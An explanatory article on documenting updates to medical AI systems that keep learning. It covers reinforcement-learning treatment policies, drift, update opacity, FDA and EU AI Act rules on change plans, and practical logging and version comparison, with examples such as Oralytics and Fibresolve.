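# Change logs for medical AI that keeps learning: recording what changed, why, and what it means for clinicians

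## What a learning medical agent is, and why its changes are hard to follow

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate risks, read scans, suggest doses and, lately, talk with patients. Some of these systems behave the same way for as long as they are in use. Others change because their makers retrain them on newer records or because they keep adjusting to the cases they handle, so the same patient data can produce different advice in March and April. A *learning medical agent* is any clinical AI system that gives advice or takes actions and whose behaviour changes with new data or experience after it enters use.

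An *update* is any change to the model, its memory, its thresholds, its data processing or its instructions that can alter the output. A *change log* is a dated record of updates in which the maker states what changed in the system's behaviour, for whom, why, and on what evidence. It is harder to write than a list of software fixes because no one programs a learned system's behaviour line by line, and people often can't work out that behaviour by inspecting the finished system.

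### States, actions, rewards and policies

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training software to make a series of decisions. One example is the treatment of septic shock, in which an infection has driven the patient's blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors raise it with the drug norepinephrine. Some patients also get a second drug, vasopressin, but the best time to start it is unsettled. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a model on that question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*.

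The *state* is the patient's recorded data at a given hour, such as blood pressure and the current norepinephrine dose. The *action* is to start vasopressin or to hold off. The *reward* is a number that scores what happened next. The Bottom Line's review of the study, *OVISS*, gives the example of one point for a fall in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. The *policy* π is the rule that maps each state s to an action a = π(s). Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over the patient's stay, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

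The software in this study learned from old records, not by trying treatments on patients, although the method is often described as trial and error. According to the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's summary, ESICM's *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), the records covered 3,608 people treated at five Californian hospitals, and the researchers then checked the software on the records of another 10,845. The finished policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would have started the drug a median of four hours into shock instead of five, at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min instead of 0.37. Lesnick, who summarised the study for JournalFeed, adds that patients whose care happened to match the policy had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81), and calls the work interesting but not practice-changing.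 That seems right, since these patients may have differed from the rest in ways the records don't show.

A learning agent's advice depends as much on the reward people choose as on the data. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* describes a policy for patients under surgery that picks among 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of blood-pressure drugs. The designers set a reward of +15 if the patient avoids kidney injury for three days after surgery and −15 otherwise, with a further −1.75 whenever blood pressure is too low. If they halved that last penalty and retrained on the same patients, the new policy may well tolerate lower pressures, even without any new evidence about kidney injury.

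### Risk models, treatment policies and language-model agents

A risk or diagnostic model takes in the patient's state and returns a probability or a label, and the clinician decides what to do. Its maker changes it mainly by retraining it on newer or larger datasets, sometimes with a new design. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case, Fibresolve, which reads chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Version 1 used the scan alone. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes in age, sex and a breathing measurement. When those are missing, the system uses version 1.

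A treatment policy, like the vasopressin model, recommends the action itself. Its advice in one hour helps shape the patient's condition in the next, so a small change in the policy can lead to a different course of treatment.

A language-model agent reads and writes text, and may look things up or carry out several steps on its own. Its maker can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on chosen examples. The agent may also keep a memory of notes from earlier cases, which the software gives to the model alongside later ones. With a memory, the agent's advice can change while every number inside the model stays the same. Other parts of the product can change too. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued a discussion paper on products of this kind. A law firm's account of it, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory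 Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), mentions prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails as well as the model. It also mentions updates by the outside company whose general-purpose model the device is built on. The device maker may have to discover such an update before it can log it.

### Locked, periodically updated and continuously learning systems

A locked system has fixed parameters, and the same input gives the same result every time. *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* (Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with an adaptive system, which keeps learning from the data it gathers in use. Many systems fall between the two. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) distinguishes conventional updating, where somebody notices a problem and the maker collects data and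 issues a fix, from dynamic updating, where the maker monitors performance constantly but still releases each update separately. In continuous updating, new data feeds back into the model as part of its ordinary operation. A log can give each separate release a dated entry, but a model that shifts a little with every case has no obvious event to date, so its maker has to decide how often to compare it with its earlier state.

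Clinicians today mostly use systems that are locked between releases. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Larger changes generally need a new submission. The main exception is a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which FDA authorises in advance and which lists the changes a maker may make and how the maker will test each one. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a PCCP does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning.

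Treatment policies from reinforcement learning are further from clinical use. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, still calls for prospective validation before anyone deploys them.

Language-model agents are new to medicine, and sources disagree about whether FDA has cleared one. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 devices on FDA's list and states that none uses a large language model. Yet in December 2025 FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that talks patients with type 2 diabetes through their insulin adjustments. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a language model handles UpDoc's conversation while a locked algorithm computes the dose. The claim that UpDoc is the first comes from the company. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence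 Determination Decision Summary* for the app refers to a "Conversation Service" and never uses the phrase "language model", which may explain the miscount. UpDoc is a borderline case of a learning medical agent. Its change plan requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic but lets the company alter the default glucose target and the number of readings that go into an average. Either change could alter the dose for the same patient without any learning.

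### How often authorised devices have changed

The best count of actual updates is already dated, as it covers FDA approvals only up to July 2023. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) counted an approval as an update if it named as its predecessor an AI device from the same maker with the same product code. They found 416 distinct devices behind 567 approvals. Of these devices, 101 had received at least one update. Only six reported retraining on new data, while 55 added a new prediction task. The median gap between an approval and the next update was 17 months, and the shortest was three and a half. After adjusting for devices too new to have been updated, the researchers estimated that about 20% of devices receive some kind of update within two years, and 1.4% receive retraining.

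The approvals also show how little a maker could write about a change and still have the device approved. Makers gave some indication of how much data they used for retraining for only three of the six retrained devices. For another 22 devices, they reported a change to the model without specifying it, using phrases like "additional algorithmic enhancements". The method could only detect changes that led to a new submission, so the count leaves out smaller ones.

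Newer figures mostly cover permission to make changes rather than the changes themselves. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a change plan. In radiology, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 34 AI devices with such plans up to April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025, and finds that most of the planned modifications concern retraining, wider compatibility and tuning of the algorithm. Retraining, which was rare in the older data, is now among the changes for which makers most often seek permission in advance.

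### Drift, and copies that part ways

The usual reason to retrain a model is *drift*, which happens when patients, measurements or clinical practice change over time and the model's training data becomes a poorer guide. Hatherley gives three examples. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same information arrives in a different format. A neighbourhood may grow richer, which changes the diseases its residents bring to the clinic. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, prompting worried people to come in who would once have stayed at home.

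Retraining can repair the damage, but it can also cause new damage. Adding data sometimes lowers a model's accuracy, either overall or for the group on which it was already least accurate, and the order of the training examples can also change the finished model. A newer version may therefore be worse than the one it replaces, or better for some patients and worse for others.

*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) distinguishes a system's change over time from the divergence that appears between copies of it when each learns from its own hospital's data. Two hospitals with the same product may then get different answers for identical patients.

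Wu and colleagues measured how large this effect can be, using models that look for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They trained a model at each of three American hospitals and tested it at the other two, then retrained it on 5,000 images from the new hospital and tested it again at both the new hospital and the original one. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained the model from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston for the National Institutes of Health hospital, its AUC rose from 0.782 to 0.850 at the new hospital but fell from 0.878 to 0.610 in Boston. Across all six pairings, the average gain at the new site was 0.075 and the average loss at the old one was 0.176. The retraining method was simple, and a developer who mixed old images in with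 the new would probably lose less. But a log entry reading "retrained on additional data, performance improved" would have badly misled clinicians in Boston, even though it was true at the new hospital.

Makers can prevent the divergence with federated learning, which trains the copies together without moving each hospital's data off site. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that many hospitals could not afford the computing equipment, and that a single shared model may serve some patients less well than a local one. If copies diverge, each needs its own log.

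### Update opacity

Hatherley calls the resulting difficulty *update opacity*. It occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot say why, in general, the current version gives output y for an input x when a previous version gave z for the same x. It is a subtype of inference opacity, the more familiar problem that experts cannot say why a single version of a model gives y for x.

An explanation of the current version therefore can't show why its advice changed. Suppose that in March the vasopressin policy advised waiting for a patient with a moderate norepinephrine dose and rising lactate. After an update in April, it advises starting at once for a patient who is the same in every relevant respect. An explanation tool run on the April version identifies the dose and the lactate as the most heavily weighted factors. This tells the doctor something about the April advice, but it can't account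 for the change, because both facts were also true of the March patient and available to the March version. The advice changed because the two versions weigh the same facts differently, and an explanation of the April version doesn't show how the March version weighed them.

One could run the explanation tool on both versions of the model and compare the results. Hatherley calls such two-sided explanations bi-factual and thinks they are worth developing. They address the right question, but a separate method produces each post hoc explanation after the fact and only approximates what the model does, so a comparison of two is subject to the errors of both.

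Better test results do not make the changes easier to follow either. The two versions of Fibresolve agreed on 96.7% of 300 test patients. Version 2 was slightly more sensitive (44.6% against 41.0%) and slightly more specific (88.0% against 86.6%), though the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Together, these figures imply that the verdict changed for ten patients, from wrong to right for eight and from right to wrong for two. A doctor whose patient resembles one of the ten cannot tell from the percentages whether the update corrected the verdict or made it wrong, or why the verdict changed.

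Hatherley argues that updates cause the most trouble for the users who knew the old version best. They had learned when to rely on it and when to overrule it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong without notice. Experiments have found that people and AI working together can lose accuracy for a time after an update.

### The double-standard objection

It may seem unfair to expect software to explain its changes better than doctors do. When doctors change their minds, they often don't tell colleagues why, and many who follow clinical guidelines could not give the reasons for the latest revision.

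Hatherley replies first that unexplained change does harm wherever it happens. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice on protective equipment changed often and without clear reason, which left doctors confused and distrustful. Hatherley also argues that models differ from people. A colleague can explain why their advice has changed since last month. A small update can alter a model's responses dramatically, whereas human expertise is more stable. People also tend to defer to automated advice, and a single model may influence millions of decisions at once.

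This objection works better against the comparison with a colleague than against the comparison with a guideline, since a guideline also reaches a great many patients and can't be questioned. If guidelines are still less troubling, it is because a doctor can usually find the committee's written reasons for a revision. With a retrained model there may be no such reasons, only new data and a new set of numbers. The objection is therefore a fair argument for holding software to the standard of a well-kept guideline, which is roughly what a change log is meant to do.

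### What a change log must answer

A clinician who opens the log after an update needs to know how the system's advice has changed, for which patients, and in which hospital's copy. They also need to know whether the cause was new data, a different reward, a moved threshold, or a supplier's new language model. The maker must state how sure it is of the change and, separately, of its cause, because good evidence that the advice changed does not show what changed it. The maker must also state whether clinicians on their next shift should carry on as before, double-check the advice for a particular group of patients, or stop relying on it for that group.

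## What regulators require a change record to contain

A maker can comply with the law without answering all of those questions, and it does not have to put its answers in one place. It divides the information among a plan for the regulator, labelling for users, a public summary and its own files. In the United States, much of the apparent regulation is non-binding advice. The European Union's rules on high-risk AI are binding but do not yet apply to medical devices.

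### The three parts of an American change plan

FDA set out the contents of a PCCP in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025. In a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff stressed that a plan is optional. A maker without one can still submit each significant change for review. Both versions divide a plan into a list of intended changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The details below come from the 2024 version.

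In the *description of modifications*, the maker lists each intended change with a specific rationale and the performance it expects afterwards. FDA prefers a short list of changes that the maker can test. Typical changes are retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from a new scanner, or adding an input such as age. Every change must stay within the device's intended use. The maker of Fibresolve updated the device under such a plan.

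The maker should also specify how often the software will change, whether staff or the software itself will make the changes, and whether all hospitals will get the same version. If versions will differ, the maker should describe the local conditions that warrant it. FDA is willing to consider continuous learning but regards it as more complex, and suggests that makers limit how far the software can change by itself.

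The *modification protocol* describes how the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update for each change. Developers must not see the test cases during training. FDA also asks what the maker will do if it uses the same test cases repeatedly, because developers can gradually learn which adjustments score well on them.

The maker sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Comparing with the original helps catch a series of small losses that can each pass against the version before but add up to a large one. If a version fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records it and does not release the change.

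In the *impact assessment*, the maker compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits against risks such as bias, and considers how the changes may affect one another and what their combined effect would be. The maker writes the assessment before making any of the changes, so it is a forecast and can't be reused as a record of what an update did.

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a monitor in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, provided that its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, stays within a set margin of the original's. The retrained model passes the test, and the maker updates the labelling and tells users. It needs no new submission. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan does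 not cover prediction, so the maker needs a new authorisation before adding that claim.

Such a test can miss changes in individual patients' results. Suppose the original monitor caught 900 of 1,000 emergencies and the margin is three percentage points. A new version that catches 890 could pass even if it misses 40 emergencies that the old one caught and catches 30 that the old one missed. The maker would have followed the plan and could truthfully report that sensitivity fell by one point, but clinicians would not learn from that figure that the result had changed for 70 patients.

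### What users and the public should learn

If a device has a plan, FDA recommends that its labelling (which includes the instructions for use) mention the plan and explain that the device uses machine learning and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the maker should add a description of the change, a summary of current performance, the relevant data and test evidence, and an explanation of how it made the change.

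The maker should also describe how it will tell users about updates. FDA offers updated instructions and a version history as examples, so neither is compulsory. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) also mentions release notes or a version history in its summary of the August 2025 version of the guidance. The labelling should match the version the user has, including any site-specific changes. If the labelling includes a change that the maker has not yet made, the device might count as misbranded, which is an offence.

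The public summary that accompanies an authorisation should cover the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance a change must reach and how users will learn of it. Makers may leave out trade secrets. Because the summary comes out before the changes are made, readers have to look elsewhere to find out which ones took place.

FDA put some of its most useful ideas for a change log in an appendix, as questions for makers to consider, and a maker may answer no. It asks how users will see the version number when they review an output, whether they can decline an update or read the new labelling before they install it, and whether the maker can return devices to an earlier version. It also asks whether the maker will rerun stored data from earlier patients through the updated model, and whether it plans to tell people when the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. A maker that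 did this would supply the case-by-case comparison that the monitor's sensitivity figure leaves out.

### Which parts bind the maker

In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the August 2025 version, which states that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Makers often follow the recommendations anyway because the staff who wrote them also review the makers' submissions, but a clinician can't use the guidance to demand a version history.

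The binding requirements begin with a statute that Congress passed in 2022. Under the text in govinfo's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a maker needs no further application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. FDA may require a plan to include labelling for safe use as the device changes, performance requirements, and notification if the device does not function as intended. The power to require notification would not cover a vasopressin policy that starts the drug an hour earlier after retraining, if its maker intended that change, because the policy is still functioning as intended.

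A maker with a plan must follow it. If the maker departs from the plan, FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and can seek a seizure or an injunction. The maker must also document each change under its quality system, which has had to follow the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. It must supply adequate directions for use. If the device's label carries a unique identifier, a new version or model needs a new identifier. A hospital that records these identifiers can at least tell when one version replaced another.

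The PCCP guidance does not cover changes too small to need a submission. The maker documents them in its own files and, if the device went through premarket approval (FDA's most demanding route), also reports them to the agency periodically. The guidance gives no numerical threshold for how large a change must be before users are told about it. For now, the guidance also has limited reach because few AI devices have a change plan.

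### FDA's later papers

FDA has published other documents on AI devices, but none adds a duty to explain updates. In January 2025 it issued a draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers how makers should manage these devices throughout their lives and includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of what a model does and how well. FDA marked the draft as not for implementation. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed it among its priorities for the next 12 months, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

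The August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI has even less force. Arnold & Porter describe it as a framework for dialogue that sets no current expectations. But FDA raises a problem in it that is relevant to change logs. Makers that build on another company's model know little about how that company trained it. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), this makes it hard to attribute a behaviour or error to the device itself. Such a maker may be able to show that its device's answers changed but have no way to find out why.

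### The EU AI Act

The EU set its requirements in legislation rather than guidance. The AI Act (official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) imposes its main duties on *providers* (here, the makers) of high-risk systems, and some on *deployers* (here, the hospitals). An AI medical device is high-risk if device law already requires an independent body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

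Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risky situations, spot possible substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Such a log differs from a change log. It might show that the system advised vasopressin at 14:05 on a given day, but it need not show what the previous version would have advised. For medical systems, Article 12 does not list the version number among the things to record. A maker that records it anyway lets investigators link each piece of advice to the version that produced it.

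Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions for use that include the system's accuracy, its known risks, its performance for particular groups where appropriate, and the maintenance it needs, including software updates. The instructions must also list any changes to the system and its performance that the provider specified in advance at the first conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. A hospital should therefore know from the start what kinds of change to expect. The article does not separately require the provider to send the hospital a notice comparing the old and new versions after each update.

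The Act's main test for a change is whether it is a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

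This is close to the American plan, although the Act is much less specific about what the description must contain. The exemption refers only to systems that continue to learn. The maker of a system that stays locked between releases can probably rely on the definition instead, since retraining that was planned in the first assessment is not an unforeseen change.

The technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities, is the closest thing in the Act to a change log. Annex IV lists what it must contain. The provider must identify the version and its relation to earlier ones, describe the changes it determined in advance and how the system will stay compliant through them, and describe the relevant changes it has made over the system's life. It must also explain the system's general logic and the reasons for its main design choices. Clinicians have no general right to see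 this file. The 2026 amendments let more companies use a simplified form of the documentation, which was already available to small firms. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies with fewer than 750 employees now qualify if they stay under a financial ceiling.

### When the EU rules apply, and how they fit with device law

The high-risk rules apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than previously scheduled. The EU set this date in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear, so companies should not count on a further delay.

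But the standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, mentions only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Makers therefore don't yet have an agreed standard for describing predetermined changes.

Devices already on the market before August 2028 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. According to Legal 500, this is assessed for each type and model. A good change log could become legal evidence, since a maker may have to show that its updates after the deadline were minor. The rule also gives makers a reason to describe their updates as minor, which regulators should keep in mind when reading the log.

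The AI Act adds to the EU's medical device rules. The notified body, the independent organisation that assesses a device, is to check the AI requirements as part of the same procedure, and the maker can keep a single technical file for both. But device law has its own tests for which changes need the notified body's approval, so the maker has to check an update against two sets of rules. The Omnibus did more to resolve overlaps for machinery, which it moved to a part of the Act where products are governed mainly by their own sector's law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

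Since 2 August 2026, there has been a duty to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. A patient who talks to a medical chatbot should therefore learn that it is software, but the duty does not extend to telling the patient that the software has changed.

### The United Kingdom and the joint principles

In October 2023, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada published joint principles for change plans. A plan should be limited in scope, proportionate to risk, based on evidence, transparent, and designed for the whole life of the device. For transparency, the regulators recommend that makers characterise the device before and after a change and watch for departures from expected performance.

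In June 2024, the regulators then published principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. Makers should work out who needs information, what those people need, and when and where they can best use it. Makers may also need to notify people when they update a device. They should communicate the device's *logic*, meaning how it reaches its results, but only when that information is available. None of these principles is binding.

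In 2026 the MHRA's expert group devoted a paper to drift and significant change. The two are awkward to combine in one rule because a locked model can lose accuracy when a hospital's patients change, even though its maker has altered nothing. A duty triggered by modification would not apply, and only monitoring would reveal the problem. If the maker then retrains the model to correct the drift, that modification may be significant even if its only purpose was to restore the earlier performance. A useful log would need one entry for the change in patients and another for the retraining.

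### Who must be told what

The table sets out the main duties and recommendations. "Advice" means that a regulator recommends the step without requiring it.

| Who receives the information | What the maker provides | When | Duty or advice | Must the maker give a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for a change plan | Intended changes, tests, pass marks and risks | Before authorisation | The plan is optional; most of its detailed contents are advice | A rationale for each intended change (advice) |
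| FDA, for a significant change outside a plan | A new submission | Before release | Duty | Evidence of safety and effectiveness; no set account of why outputs differ |
| The US maker's own files | A record of the change and its approval | At each change | Duty | The PCCP guidance sets no format for one |
| US users | Updated labelling with the change, current performance and data | As the maker implements changes | Advice, apart from adequate directions for use | No |
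| The US public | Planned changes, tests and means of informing users | At authorisation | Details of the plan are advice | No |
| EU notified body | A substantial modification, for a new assessment | Before the modified system goes into use | Duty from 2 August 2028 | No set account of why outputs differ |
| EU authorities | Technical file with versions and relevant changes | Ready for inspection and up to date | Duty from 2 August 2028 | Reasons for main design choices |
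| EU hospitals | Instructions with accuracy, upkeep and predetermined changes | With the system | Duty from 2 August 2028 | No |
| Users in the US, Canada and UK, under the joint principles | The device's characteristics before and after a change | Around each update | Advice | No; its logic when available |

### Whether the rules ask why the model behaves differently

Judging by the last column, regulators ask for evidence of performance and a description of the change, but seldom for an account of how the model's reasoning changed. FDA does ask for a rationale for every planned modification and a justification for any change to the model's architecture, but these are the maker's reasons for making the change, and they come before it. "We retrained the model because its false-alarm rate was too high" is a good rationale, but a nurse who reads it still won't know why the new version gave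 no alarm for a patient who would have set off the old one.

FDA also mentions root-cause analysis, but for an update that has failed its tests. If the maker can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it may rerun the tests. If an update passes, the maker can release it without this analysis, no matter how many individual results the update has changed.

The AI Act requires more explanation. Where applicable, the instructions for use must describe any features that help to explain the system's output, and must help deployers to interpret it. Annex IV also requires a description of the system's general logic. A provider can meet each of these duties by describing only the current version, but that does not explain why the advice changed, as the March and April versions of the vasopressin policy showed. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that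 rest on AI, but it covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and emergency triage, and most medical devices become high-risk by a different route. Even where Article 86 applies, the explanation concerns one decision by one version.

The finding therefore holds for the American and European rules, and the joint principles go no further than mentioning logic. Requiring a reason for every changed output may not help, because makers often don't know the reason and, if required to give one, may write something as empty as the "additional algorithmic enhancements" in FDA's older approvals. A more serious weakness in the rules is that makers don't have to report which patients would now get different advice. They could do this without understanding the model's reasoning, as long as they had kept the old version and a set of cases to run through both versions.

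## Saving versions and testing whether behaviour really changed

Retraining tends to overwrite the model's parameters, thresholds in settings files, and the earlier state of the patient records. If nobody copies these first, they are usually lost, along with any explanation that would have depended on them. Work on a change log therefore starts before retraining, when these copies are saved.

### What to save at each update

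| What to save | What nobody can establish later without it |
|---|---|
| The old version in runnable form: parameters, code and the versions of the software packages it needs | What the old version would have advised for a new patient |
| Training data lineage: which records went into each version, from where, up to what date and in what order | Whether new patients, or the removal of old ones, changed the behaviour |
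| Random seeds, the starting numbers behind the computer's random choices | Whether repeating the same training gives the same model |
| The reward definition, for a treatment policy | Whether the evidence changed or the designers began to value outcomes differently |
| Thresholds and other settings | Whether the risk estimates moved or only the cut-off for an alert |
| Inputs as the system received them, including estimated values, with the code that prepared them | Why the system gave the advice it gave on a particular day |
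| Action probabilities, for a system that chooses partly at random | Whether a different action came from a different policy or a different random draw |
| Memory contents, for an agent that keeps notes | Why the advice changed while the model's parameters stayed the same |
| The reference case set, with every version's outputs | Which patients would now get different advice |

The *reference case set* is a fixed collection of patient cases that the maker runs through every version to compare the outputs case by case. The maker has to keep these cases out of training, like any other test cases. It should also keep the version the regulator first authorised, because FDA recommends comparing later versions with the original.

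Makers need to save old versions in a form that they can still run. They should store the code and package versions with the parameters, because a parameter file is of little use in three years if the software that reads it has changed. A maker that builds on a supplier's language model may have no copy to save, but it can run the reference set through the model at regular intervals and store the answers for comparison when the model changes.

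Much of the practical experience comes from phone apps that use reinforcement learning to decide when to send health prompts. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, draw on three trials of such apps. They advise developers to log all inputs, outputs, model states, update steps and sources of randomness, so that someone can later reconstruct exactly what the algorithm did.

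They also describe a trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity with an algorithm that uses recent step counts. When some counts arrived late, the algorithm used estimates instead. The team didn't log the estimates, and the real counts overwrote them when they came in. The stored data is now a more accurate record of how much people walked, but nobody can reconstruct the decisions that relied on the estimates.

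During the pilot study of MiWaves, an app for young adults who want to cut down on cannabis, the developers found a bug that made the algorithm get the time of day wrong. They fixed it while the study was running. The fix involved no learning, but it still counts as an update. The developers gave the corrected algorithm a new version number, so anyone can trace each decision to the code that produced it.

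Some updates are outside the developers' control. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the manufacturer of a fitness tracker may change how the device counts steps without telling the developers whose app depends on it. The log would then show the same app version before and after the app's inputs changed.

### Logging a policy that changed every Sunday

The third app, Oralytics, prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth properly. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a trial with 79 participants that ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Each participant got an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send them a prompt. Every Sunday morning it updated its policy using the data from all participants so far, so a participant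 who brushed equally badly on a Friday and the following Monday could be under a different policy on each day.

The policy also involves chance. For a participant in state s, the algorithm estimates the advantage of a prompt, meaning the expected reward with a prompt minus the expected reward without one. It models this advantage as f(s)·β, where f(s) lists features such as the time of day and recent brushing, and β holds the weight of each feature. Because the weights are uncertain, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over them and computes

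π = E[ρ(f(s)·β)],

the average over that distribution of ρ, an S-shaped function that gives a higher value for a larger advantage. It then sends a prompt with probability π.

Suppose the probability of sending a prompt, π, is 0.6 in two successive weeks. A participant may get a prompt on the first Monday but not on the second, even though the policy has not changed. If π instead rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the policy has changed considerably, even if the participant gets a prompt both times. Someone who has only the list of prompts cannot distinguish these cases, so the log has to include the probabilities. Researchers also need them to estimate how a different policy would have performed.

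A companion paper, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024), explains why a version number is not enough for an online learner. A report on a fixed model can just name the version. With an online learner, the team has to index and save every policy update and the data used for it, plus the code and package versions if anyone changes the code during the trial.

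The log should also record breakdowns. The Oralytics service went down for two days in November and two in January, affecting 23 and 24 participants respectively, whose phones used the last schedule they had received. On three other occasions, the software could not read its database and chose prompts with a probability of 0.5, regardless of how the person had been brushing. Without a record of these failures, an analyst might spend a long time studying the policy to explain prompts that the failures had caused.

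The team still lost data on seven of the 79 participants. An engineering fault caused the system to save their records incorrectly, so the researchers had to leave them out of their analyses. The team was publishing on this subject at the time, so a maker with less interest in logging should expect to lose more.

A team can best check whether it has saved enough by replaying the updates. In Oralytics and MiWaves, the researchers recomputed the model's parameters from the stored data after each update and compared them with the parameters in the deployment log. A mismatch would mean something was missing or wrong. Trying this before release also makes sense, because the developers can still add whatever the log lacks.

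### Comparing two versions case by case

Once the maker has both versions and a reference set, it runs every case through both versions and counts four groups: *a* cases that both versions get right, *b* that only the old version gets right, *c* that only the new version gets right, and *d* that both get wrong. With *n* cases, accuracy changes by (c − b)/n. That difference alone does not show how many cases changed, as in the intensive care monitor example.

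The *compatibility score* isolates the new errors. It is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = a / (a + b).

Hatherley takes this definition from a 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues on how updates affect people who work with AI. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. In each group *b* case, users' experience of the old version now misleads them.

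A high compatibility score doesn't show that an update is an improvement, because an update that changes nothing scores a perfect 1. Hatherley notes that developers who aim for higher compatibility tend to give up some improvement in performance. The score also weights all errors equally, so a missed cancer counts the same as an unnecessary scan.

Judging whether a changed output is an improvement or an error also depends on knowing the right answer. Hatherley's example is sepsis, which has no universally accepted definition or test. The maker of a sepsis model can still count and list the patients whose output changed, but can't confidently sort those changes into improvements and errors.

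### The Fibresolve update, patient by patient

Fibresolve, the lung-scan system, is one of the few systems whose published figures allow this kind of reconstruction. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on 300 patients, of whom 83 had idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) and 217 had some other lung disease. Surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of them, so for most patients the diagnosis is about as reliable as this field can provide. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of patients.

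| Patients | Version 1 right | Version 2 right | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 with IPF (sensitivity) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3 |
| 217 without IPF (specificity) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +3 |
| All 300 | 222 | 228 | +6 |

The two versions agreed on 290 of 300 patients (96.7%), so ten outputs changed. Because the output is either positive or negative, each change either corrected an error or introduced one. With c corrections and b new errors, c + b = 10 and c − b = 6, which gives the eight corrections and two new errors already mentioned. Version 2 got 220 of the 222 patients whom version 1 got right, for a compatibility score of 99.1%.

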